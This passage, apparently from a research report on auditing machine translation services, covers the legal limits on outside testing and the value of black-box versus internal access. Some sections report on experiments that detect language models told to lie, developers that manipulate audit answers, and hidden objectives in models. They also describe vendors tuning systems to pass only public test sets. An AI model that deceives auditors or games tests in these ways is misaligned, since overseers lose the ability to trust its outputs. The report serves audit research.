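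In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), Google researchers used a dialect classifier to select more training speech. This reduced one recogniser's disparity for African American English by 38.9 percent, which would shrink a 10-point gap to about 6 points. The result shows that a vendor can reduce the gap with better data, but not that customers received the improved model.

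In moderation, outside scrutiny may have improved Perspective, which researchers have studied far more than Google's other moderation service. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues read, neutral mentions of minority groups accounted for 6 percent of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 15 to 27 percent for the other four services. However, Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, has also done its own research on this fault, so outside audits may not explain the difference.

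### What did Google change in its translations?

On 6 December 2018 Google announced that Google Translate would show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. The feature covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. For example, it now translated *O bir doktor* as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". Google acknowledged that the service had reproduced existing biases by giving only one answer, and described the change as part of a company-wide effort to promote fairness and reduce bias in machine learning.

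Google did not credit any outside test. Prates and colleagues had released their study about three months earlier, and people had been sharing Turkish examples online since 2017. Either could have influenced Google, but the feature needed new models, so work on it was probably under way before the study appeared. The choice of Turkish fits the examples already circulating, but the timing alone doesn't establish what prompted the change.

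The first version produced separate masculine and feminine translations and showed them only if they matched in everything except gender. Google itself reported that mismatches kept the service from showing both for up to 40 percent of eligible Turkish queries. In April 2020 Google switched to a method that makes one translation and then rewrites it in the other gender. It also extended the feature to translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English. Google defined bias as choosing a gender that the source text leaves open, and said the new method reduced it by 95 percent for Turkish, compared with 60 percent for the old method.

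Outside tests haven't confirmed these figures, and nobody appears to have run the same sentences through the website before and after either change. Farkas and Németh used the document translator, Piazzolla and colleagues used the API, and both tools still gave a single, usually masculine, answer. The change had therefore reached some website visitors but not people who used other parts of the service.

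### Can a vendor repair the test and little else?

A company that wants better publicity has a reason to improve only what auditors measure. *Saving Face* tested facial-analysis products on several tasks, using a new set of celebrity photographs. Companies that had faced earlier audits had smaller gaps between groups than those that hadn't, so their repairs worked on faces outside the original test. But Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing gender, the task auditors had publicly tested them on. *Saving Face* suggests that audits may motivate companies to fix only the audited task.

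Because the WinoMT challenge set is public, a translation vendor could make an even narrower repair by storing correct translations of all 3,888 sentences. It could then score almost 100 percent without changing anything for its users. Less crudely, it could train the model on thousands of similar sentences about a doctor and a nurse. The model would then learn to match a pronoun to the right one of two people, but might still translate a woman's CV as if a man had written it.

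There appears to be no published evidence that a translation vendor has done either. An auditor could check by running new sentences of the same kind alongside the published ones, which is also a reason to keep some test sentences private. If a service's accuracy rose from 53 to 90 percent on the old sentences but stayed near 53 on the new ones, the vendor would have fixed little beyond the published sentences. Kappl's study can't settle the question because it tested German versions of the sentences without also testing the English originals.

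## What do contracts and laws allow an outside researcher to do?

An outside researcher can generally test a commercial translation service through its API and publish the results. Google and Amazon attach conditions to this, and DeepL's and Microsoft's terms are unclear about whether it is allowed. A researcher who breaks the terms is more likely to lose their account than to be prosecuted. No general law in the United States or the European Union requires vendors to publish how often their translations fail, and the EU's main right of access to company data doesn't cover standalone translation services.

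### What do the vendors' terms allow?

Some terms ban testing or publishing the results, while others allow it on a condition, such as disclosing enough detail for others to repeat the test. Google Cloud's terms include both kinds of rule. Customers may not publish any benchmark of two network-security products, but they may publish tests of other services, including translation, if they meet certain conditions.

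The table lists the main rules. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT Translate, is the example of a language-model provider. "No specific rule" means the main terms don't mention the subject.

| Terms and version | Automated queries | Publishing test results | Comparing competitors | Keeping outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 8 June 2026 | Allowed through the API | Conditional: the publication must let others repeat the test, and Google may test the customer's public products | Same conditions | Allowed, but not for training similar models |
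| Google's consumer services, 22 May 2024 | Banned where the site's instructions to programs disallow them | No specific rule | No specific rule | Allowed, but not for developing AI models |
| DeepL Pro, July 2026 copy | Allowed through the API; on the web, only at human speed | Unclear: a ban on "benchmark or other capacity testing" | Unclear, for the same reason | Allowed, but not for training translation models |
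| Microsoft APIs, August 2021 copy | Allowed within Microsoft's limits | Testing banned without a written agreement | Same ban | Not for unapproved performance tests |
| AWS, 11 May 2026 | Allowed through the API | Conditional: the customer must let others repeat the test, inform AWS, and let AWS test the customer's products | Allowed on the same conditions | Allowed, but not for training AI models |
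| OpenAI's consumer terms, 11 December 2024 | Automatic extraction of outputs banned | No specific rule | No specific rule | Allowed, but not for developing competing models |

Google Cloud's conditions are easy for most researchers to meet. A customer who publishes a test must let Google test the customer's own public products in return, but few hospitals or universities offer any that Google would want to test. The customer must also run the test itself, so a charity that hires a university laboratory should have the laboratory open its own account. Hiring bilingual people to judge the output is probably fine, since they don't query the service. Anyone testing on behalf of a "hyperscale public cloud provider", such as Microsoft or Amazon, needs Google's written consent.

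AWS (2026) expressly allows "comparative tests" and lets customers have third parties run them. But customers must give AWS all the information needed to repeat a test. Read literally, this duty applies to anyone who runs a test, even if they never publish the results.

The replication conditions promote good science, but they can conflict with keeping some test sentences private so that a vendor can't fix only the sentences it has seen. An auditor who withholds half the sentences probably hasn't disclosed "all information necessary to replicate" the test. A hospital that tests real patient documents has a similar problem, since it may be unable to release them even with the names removed. An auditor could publish everything and write new sentences for the next test, but this would take extra work and make comparisons over time less exact.

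Auditors also give a vendor their test sentences simply by using its service. AWS may store text sent to Amazon Translate and use it to improve the service, unless the customer opts out. Google Cloud promises not to train models on customers' data without permission. DeepL reserves the right to store text from its free API "perpetually". An auditor who wants to reuse a private test set should check the vendor's terms before submitting any of it.

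### Does DeepL ban quality tests?

DeepL's *Previous Terms & Conditions* forbid customers to use its services "to perform benchmark or other capacity testing of DeepL's technical infrastructure". The words "capacity" and "infrastructure" suggest a ban on load tests, which flood a server with requests to find out how many it can handle. If that is all the clause covers, it does not stop a researcher from translating a few hundred sentences about doctors and publishing the results.

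The clause could also be read more broadly, because the same document says that the API gives customers use of "technical infrastructure based on machine learning". If that phrase includes the translation model, the clause might ban quality tests too. German law would probably govern a contract with this Cologne company, and it resolves doubts about standard terms against the party that wrote them. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely to prevail, but no court appears to have decided the question.

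Customers must also use DeepL "solely" for their internal purposes, and DeepL could argue that publishing an audit goes beyond those purposes. A researcher can remove these doubts by getting DeepL's written permission, but asking gives the company advance notice of the audit and a chance to refuse.

DeepL also rejects customers that provide machine translation services, and names Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. This wouldn't stop most universities, but it might affect a research group that offers its own free translator online. The version of the terms matters too. ConductAtlas' *DeepL Terms and Conditions* (2026) dates one version to 5 May 2026, and the heading "Previous" on DeepL's page suggests that new customers may have to accept different terms. DeepL says free accounts have a separate contract.

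### What does Microsoft allow?

Microsoft's position is the hardest to establish. In August 2021, its API terms banned customers from using its APIs, or data obtained through them, for performance testing without a signed agreement (Microsoft, 2021). This went further than a ban on publishing results, because it also covered unpublished tests.

It is unclear whether that ban applies to Azure Translator. Microsoft lists its translation API under its Azure product terms, which are a separate contract. But those terms also mention the older API terms in a passage about software for legal searches, which suggests the older terms still apply to some products.

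Another clause applies to competitors. Law Insider's *Common use of COMPETITIVE BENCHMARKING Clause in Contracts* attributes it to "Online Services Terms", the former name of Microsoft's cloud contract. Under this clause, a company that sells a rival service must waive any ban on benchmarking that service or stop using Microsoft's. A university with no rival service would have nothing to waive. A researcher who wants to test Azure Translator should ask Microsoft which terms apply, preferably in writing.

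### Can an auditor automate the public website?

Google's general terms forbid automated access that violates a website's machine-readable instructions, which are usually in a robots.txt file listing the pages that programs should avoid. OpenAI's consumer terms more broadly forbid users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Neither prohibits pasting in sentences by hand and publishing the answers.

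Auditors have the least freedom to automate on the websites that most people use. They can query the API instead, but it may run a different model from the website's, as Google's does. Pasting in several hundred short sentences by hand is tedious but feasible. Manual entry would be impractical for the millions of queries that Hartmann and colleagues sent to moderation services.

### What can a researcher do with the outputs?

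Google Cloud treats output from its generative AI services as the customer's data, and AWS and DeepL also leave the rights in translations with the customer. An auditor can therefore quote a mistranslation in a paper without worrying that the vendor owns it. All three companies restrict the use of outputs to build similar or competing systems. DeepL's ban covers developing, marketing or training "a machine translation algorithm".

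If a researcher publishes a large set of outputs so that others can check the scores, a stranger could download the file and train a translation model on it. DeepL requires customers to keep the third parties they are responsible for from doing this, but it is unclear whether that includes a stranger. WMT already publishes such outputs, apparently without any legal trouble. A researcher could still reduce the risk by attaching a licence that forbids training.

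Google Cloud also prohibits reverse engineering and gives "using prompts to discover training data" as an example. Checking whether a service writes *el doctor* or *la doctora* shouldn't count as reverse engineering. However, an auditor could well break this rule by trying to make a Gemini-based translator repeat its training texts, perhaps to find out whether they include a public test set.

### What happens to someone who breaks the terms?

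The simplest penalty is closing the account, which a vendor can do without going to court. Google Cloud may immediately suspend a customer it suspects of reverse engineering or building a competing product. If a university department uses one account for all its projects, a dispute about a translation audit could interrupt unrelated work.

A vendor could also sue for breach of contract. To win substantial damages, it would generally have to prove a financial loss, which is difficult if the harm came mainly from readers learning accurate information. DeepL's terms also require customers to cover the company's losses if their breach leads a third party to make a claim against it.

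Programmers call bans on publishing test results "DeWitt clauses", after the computer scientist David DeWitt. Oracle adopted one after he published database tests in the 1980s in which its product did badly. Courts don't always enforce such clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using one that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many standard-form clauses that stop individuals from publishing reviews, including "performance assessments". It protects individuals who are party to a contract, so it may not help a researcher whose university is the customer.

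### Could testing a translation service be a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American computer-misuse law, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" and exceeding authorised access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Researchers long worried that breaking a website's terms might make their access unauthorised. ConductAtlas still lists the act beside DeepL's prohibited uses.

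The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. They sued the government in 2016 to establish that they couldn't be prosecuted for this. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that merely violating a public website's terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling is closely relevant to audits, but other courts do not have to follow it.

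The Supreme Court narrowed the act nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. This broke department rules, but he was entitled to use the database. The Court held, six to three, that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not by using parts that are open to them with a bad motive.

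By that reasoning, a paying customer who sends ordinary sentences to a translation API for a forbidden purpose probably commits no crime. But the Court didn't decide whether only a technical barrier can put an area off limits, or whether a contract can too. The Justice Department partly addressed this in 2022 with a policy against prosecuting people merely for breaking the terms of services open to the public. The policy also protects good-faith security research, but it defines this as work on security flaws, and a mistranslation usually isn't one. The department can also change the policy.

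Getting around a technical block is riskier than breaking a contract term. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the company Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. An auditor who opens a new account under another name after a ban would be in a worse position than one who overlooked a clause.

A researcher who hasn't violated computer misuse law can still be liable for breaking a contract. The analytics company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and an appeals court held in April 2022 that this probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A university might get more sympathy than hiQ, which collected the data for a business, but the university would be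 making the same legal argument.

EU law is more explicit about terms of service. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access when someone intentionally bypasses a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Its introduction adds that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. The directive sets a minimum, so national laws can still differ, but a researcher in Berlin who uses a valid DeepL API key and breaks only a benchmarking clause is unlikely to have committed a crime. DeepL could still cancel the contract. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader than the directive, since unauthorised access can be an offence even if nobody bypassed a security measure.

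### Has a vendor pursued anyone for testing translation?

No vendor appears to have sued or publicly banned a researcher for testing machine translation. Researchers have published tests of Google Translate since at least 2010, and Stanovsky and colleagues named four vendors in 2019, apparently without legal trouble. However, a closed account, a warning letter, or a study that a university's lawyers stopped before it began might never become public. Vendors' terms may therefore deter some audits, but probably too few to explain why translation audits are much rarer than audits of search engines.

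Companies have acted against researchers in other fields. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw, which Facebook called unauthorised scraping. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, accusing it of breaking X's terms by scraping posts. The campaign group had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and found that X's main aim was to punish the group for its speech.

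Both disputes involved platforms that host users' posts, so the companies could cite user privacy and data security. These arguments would be weak against someone who pays for an API and sends it invented sentences. The cases are still relevant to a translation auditor, because even a lawsuit that fails takes time and money to defend.

### Would a safe harbour help?

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises to independent researchers. ("Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, protects the same people from account suspensions. A company could let universities or other independent bodies decide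 who qualifies, or offer a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

The second promise matters because automated systems can suspend an account before anyone has considered whether the user is a researcher. An auditor might need it when testing how a language model translates police interviews, for example. Texts full of threats could trigger the vendor's misuse filters even if the auditor is only checking whether the service translates them correctly.

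Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security research to some research on model safety. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a broader commitment. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their models and publishing the results. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. But the promise is part of a system for monitoring severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so it probably wouldn't cover a study of doctors' gender in Spanish translations.

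Researchers have also sought legal protection, but in October 2024 US copyright authorities declined to exempt research on AI bias and trustworthiness from a ban on bypassing digital locks. They concluded that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, including terms of service and account suspensions, rather than from the ban. An exemption would therefore not have stopped a vendor from closing a researcher's account.

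The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect people who misuse the system. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack could claim to be testing its safeguards, and a company that has promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate to suspend them. Requiring approval in advance would reduce this risk but could exclude independent researchers and journalists. It might also give the company influence over who audits it, which is why Longpre and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to approve researchers.

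*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" that protect auditors only if they follow established best practices. It also warns against a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm done during research. For translation, a fairly simple rule might be enough. A vendor could promise not to sue or suspend anyone who tests ordinary sentences at a reasonable rate, uses no one's private data and publishes the method. This promise would protect very little misuse, because translating a sentence like "The doctor finished the shift" gives an attacker no new power.

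### Does the EU's Digital Services Act reach translation?

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public. Google Translate and DeepL return a translation to the person who asked for it, so they don't fit the definition, however many people use them.

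The act does cover translation that is part of a designated platform's service, such as Facebook's automatic translation of posts. Researchers could use the act to study failures like Facebook's mistranslation of a Palestinian worker's "good morning" as "attack them". Google Search is a designated search engine, so the act arguably covers the translation tool in its results too, even though it doesn't cover the separate Google Translate website.

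The act lets qualifying researchers collect a platform's public data, such as posts and their view counts. To get internal data, researchers must apply to a national regulator, which is Ireland's for Facebook and Google. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. This application route opened on 29 October 2025.

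Applicants must also show that they need the data to study a *systemic risk*, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, elections or public health. A project on how automatic translation changes the meaning of Arabic posts about a war could qualify, but a comparison of how fluently Facebook and DeepL translate recipes probably wouldn't. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if the data would reveal trade secrets, which might include information about its translation model.

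Unlike a voluntary safe harbour, the act can override a company's terms. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Among other things, the Commission objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping.

The act also requires very large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated content moderation is in each official EU language, but there is no equivalent requirement for translation. Facebook, for example, must give some account of how well its moderation works in Hungarian, but not of how often it mistranslates Hungarian posts.

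### How does the EU AI Act treat translation?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that qualify, such as helping officials examine asylum claims or helping judges interpret facts and law. Translation isn't on the list, so a general translation system isn't high-risk merely because a mistranslation could hurt someone.

A translation tool designed for a listed use might be high-risk, but the act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform only a "preparatory task". Recital 53, in the act's explanatory introduction, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example, on the grounds that preparatory work has very little effect on the assessment that follows.

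That reasoning is sound if a machine translates a cover letter so that a clerk can send the file to the right department. It fails if an asylum officer reads a machine translation of the applicant's testimony and judges the applicant unreliable because of a contradiction in it. The act doesn't define "initial documents", and recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating binding rules. The exemption also requires that the system not materially influence the outcome of the decision. A vendor might be able to show this for the cover letter but would struggle to do so for the testimony.

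Vendors can also use contracts to limit their legal exposure. DeepL says its services "are not intended for high-risk use" and makes each customer responsible for judging whether its use qualifies. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. An asylum office that used a general translation system to assess evidence might therefore have to document the model's accuracy without access to its internals.

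The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as asylum decisions. Where the duties apply, providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and show their documentation to the authorities on request. These duties would be of limited help to an auditor, because outside researchers have no right to test the system.

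Separate rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They cover the large language models behind some translation services. A model built only for translation probably falls outside them, since the Commission's guidelines use a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one that isn't general-purpose. Where the rules apply, developers must publish a summary of their training data and give technical documentation to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish error rates for translation into particular languages, such as Somali.

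### What does American law require?

State laws on frontier AI developers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address severe risks, including mass casualties, and don't set standards for translation quality.

The most specific American rule on machine translation is in health care. A 2024 regulation based on the Affordable Care Act covers health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. Under it, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these tests.

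The health-care regulation's translation requirement was still in force at the end of 2025, after two changes to related policies that year. In March, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 on services for people with limited English. This did not repeal the regulation, which is based on an act of Congress. In October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but not the translation requirement.

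Vendors' terms also limit medical use. Google Cloud bars customers from using its generative AI services for clinical purposes but exempts non-clinical research. An auditor could therefore test a Gemini-based translator on invented discharge instructions, but a hospital that gave the translator's output to patients might break the contract. AWS allows customers to use its AI services to support health care but says the services aren't intended to be used on their own for clinical decisions.

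The federal rule makes hospitals responsible for review, so it doesn't require Google or Microsoft to measure or disclose anything. The corrections that reviewers make to machine translations every day could form a valuable record of which errors occur in which languages, but the rule doesn't require hospitals to publish them.

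## How much can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

An outsider who can only send texts to a translation service and read the results can measure how often it mistranslates them, and can compare languages and vendors. They generally can't find out why an error happens, how many people received it or whether the vendor already knew about it. Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that the answer depends on what the auditor wants to know.

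### Why might black-box access be too little?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) begins by arguing that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Suppose a translation service gets one dose in 10,000 wrong. A test of 200 sentences containing doses would have a 2 percent chance of including even one error, and the auditor would need about 30,000 such sentences to raise that chance to 95 percent.

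An auditor with black-box access also cannot see the separate parts of a system. If a sentence is missing from a translation, the model may have skipped it or a filter may have removed it, and the output looks the same either way.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box results can mislead. The findings depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the test can correct the system's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Black-box methods are unreliable for finding the cause of a fault, and a language model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it reached it. A developer who receives only a list of bad outputs can train the model on corrected versions, but this may leave the underlying problem in place.

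With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures instead of relying on trial and error. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Auditors without white-box access can get some of the same benefit from open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. An auditor could likewise search for sentences that make an open translation model fail, then try them on Google Translate.

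White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which a finite number of queries can't do without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If an auditor can't tell a user's politics from the model's internal state, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to those politics. The same check wouldn't clear a translation model of gender bias, since the model has to represent gender to translate "she" correctly. The researchers acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

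Outside-the-box access would probably be more useful for auditing translation. Auditors can use training data to find where a fault came from, and internal test results to focus on what the vendor hasn't tested. Records of design decisions help outsiders judge whether the vendor acted responsibly. Casper and colleagues warn that without such access, a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence.

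While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

### Does an auditor need to know why a system fails?

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five of the paper's arguments against black-box audits. In her view, an audit should establish whether a system is causing harm, such as by treating Black patients badly, and the engineers who repair the system should work out where it went wrong. She argued that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest and might look only for faults that are easy to fix.

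O'Neil doesn't care whether a system reasons badly as long as it consistently passes a battery of tests. She says explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and that even the programmers don't really understand their systems. Understanding a system wouldn't remove the need to test it, because systems change in unexpected ways and need constant monitoring.

Much of this is persuasive for translation. A child who receives ten times the right dose is in danger whatever caused the translation error, and a hospital can stop using a service for Somali based on its error rate alone. The researchers who studied gender and discharge instructions didn't need to see inside Google Translate or Azure to show that these services failed.

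Her answer to the argument about unusual inputs is harder to apply. O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get, either from the company or from a regulator that demands it, so she can see how the system treated real people and doesn't have to guess which inputs matter. Under Casper and colleagues' definition, such records would count as outside-the-box access. Someone who tests DeepL through its API has no record of what its users translate and must choose or invent the sentences. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because O'Neil can do without a model's internals but relies on the company's data.

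In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) take a middle position. They consider black-box testing the minimum for a meaningful audit and compare it to crash-testing a car. Two models trained on the same data can behave very differently, so an auditor who examines only the data can't tell how either one performs. Black-box tests also keep working when a vendor changes its technology, as several translation vendors have done. But these tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur note that much of American law considers intent when assigning blame.

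### What happens when auditors get more access?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later investigated this question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied how much access an auditor had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. The auditor was a small neural network, or *probe*, that the researchers trained to carry out the audit. They used the probe's number of parameters (the values it adjusts as it learns) to represent computing capacity.

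For a task about fairness, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to give yes-or-no answers. Each classifier took five numbers as input, one of which showed which of two groups the example belonged to, and learned from 5,000 artificial examples. The probe's task was to estimate the *fairness gap*, the difference between the two groups' shares of "yes" answers. If 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other get a "yes", the gap is 0.15. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested it on 253 others.

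They scored it by its mean absolute error:

MAE = (|ĝ₁ − g₁| + |ĝ₂ − g₂| + … + |ĝₙ − gₙ|) / n

Here g is a true gap, ĝ is the probe's estimate of it, and n is the number of estimates. An estimate of 0.20 for a true gap of 0.15 contributes an error of 0.05.

Increasing the number of queries, which ranged from 4 to 100, reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Enlarging the probe from 500 parameters to as many as 200,000 reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to every internal layer, instead of the answers alone, reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate of the fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues find this intuitive, because the gap is a property of the answers and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

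Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that flipped the answer but kept the model's confidence about the same. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

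With only yes-or-no answers, the probe's result stayed at about 0.5, whatever its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08. The last internal layer added another 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged statements such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", sometimes after being told to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered correctly when it had not. The table gives the average AUROC for two of the models, using the largest probe.

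| What the probe could see | Mistral, 100 replies | Mistral, 3,000 replies | Qwen, 100 replies | Qwen, 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.614 | 0.798 | 0.697 | 0.855 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.701 | 0.884 |
| The same plus one internal layer | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| The same plus six internal layers | 0.896 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.998 |

### Can an auditor trade access for more queries?

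Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between audit resources, such as access and queries. They draw curves that each connect all the combinations of resources giving the same audit quality. If one curve includes both high access with few queries and low access with many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

The table shows how much this rate can vary. For Mistral, 3,000 replies with word probabilities were more useful than 100 replies with an internal layer (0.883 against 0.849), but for Qwen they were less useful (0.884 against 0.983). In the fairness task, a company could have refused access to the internals and offered more queries instead without hindering the auditor much. In the manipulation task, no number of queries made up for seeing only yes-or-no answers.

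Even full access didn't guarantee a good result. When the researchers tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies not used in training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made the results worse.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as a reversed effect of a known risk factor, in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Giving it the weights of two neural networks barely improved its description of them. However, 60 percent of the 1,089 problems it reported in checkable form failed the researchers' check. Most of these were real but small irregularities, and the rest didn't exist.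 One type of planted flaw affected subgroups that each contained 6 to 13 percent of patients, which makes it far more common than the unusual failures that worry Casper and colleagues.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that an automated auditor was best at finding hidden behaviours in language models when it had tools for questioning them, and that tools for inspecting their internals were less effective. But Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both, it is unclear whether the weights or the data made the difference.

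### How far do these results apply to translation?

The figures from the fairness task can't be applied to translation. The classifiers in that task took five numbers and answered yes or no, while a translation service accepts any text and can get it wrong in many ways. The probe was also trained on more than a thousand classifiers with known gaps, and nobody has a thousand translation services with known error rates. An auditor can count translation errors without a probe, but this requires people who can recognise the errors, and they are scarce. The experiments didn't have this constraint.

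Goyal and colleagues caution that their three tasks don't represent all audits. Their contour plots also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. The experiments compare black-box access only with views of a model's internals. Because the probe never received training data, documentation or user logs, they don't measure the value of this outside-the-box access, which may be what translation auditors most lack.

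The reasoning behind the fairness result does apply here. If a question is about a service's outputs, such as how often Google Translate renders doctors as male, collecting more outputs will usually help more than looking inside the service.

### What could an auditor learn about a wrong dose?

*As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021) reports errors in numbers and units from tests of two popular commercial services through their public APIs. A hypothetical error of this kind would be translating "Give 2.5 mL twice a day" into Somali as an instruction to give 25 mL.

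The auditor could send 200 instructions with different medicines, doses and units. If 12 came back with the wrong dose, the estimated error rate for such sentences would be 6 percent, with a margin of error from about 3.5 to 10 percent. A program could compare most of the numbers, which would make it practical to test the 30,000 sentences needed to look for rarer errors. Translating the same instructions into other languages would show whether the fault is specific to Somali. This is quite possible, since Azure did much worse in Somali than in Spanish when Martos and colleagues tested it. The auditor could also run the instructions through rival services, as Wu and colleagues did with three tools, to see whether a hospital would do better with one of them.

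Paired tests could narrow down what triggers the error. If "2.5 mL" is mistranslated and "3 mL" isn't, the decimal point is probably involved, and the hospital could have someone check every translated decimal.

However, an auditor who knows what triggers the error may still not know its cause. The training data may contain Somali texts with missing decimal points, the software that splits text into pieces may mishandle decimal points, or a formatting step may delete them after translation. Any of these could produce the same output. An auditor with the training data could search it for mismatched numbers, and one with access to the separate components could run the model without the formatting step.

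Without such access, researchers can only speculate. *Comprehension of medication-related information translated from Japanese to Southeast Asian Languages* reports that Google Translate's output scored higher in Indonesian and Vietnamese than in Thai and Burmese. The paper attributes this to the amount of text available online in each language. That may well be right, but comparing scores for four languages can't separate the effect of training data from differences in grammar, texts or participants.

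Even partial access would help the auditor check the dose. If the service returned the probability of each possible next word, the auditor could look for sentences in which "2.5" was only slightly more probable than "25". These near misses don't appear in the translations, but an update to the model could turn them into errors.

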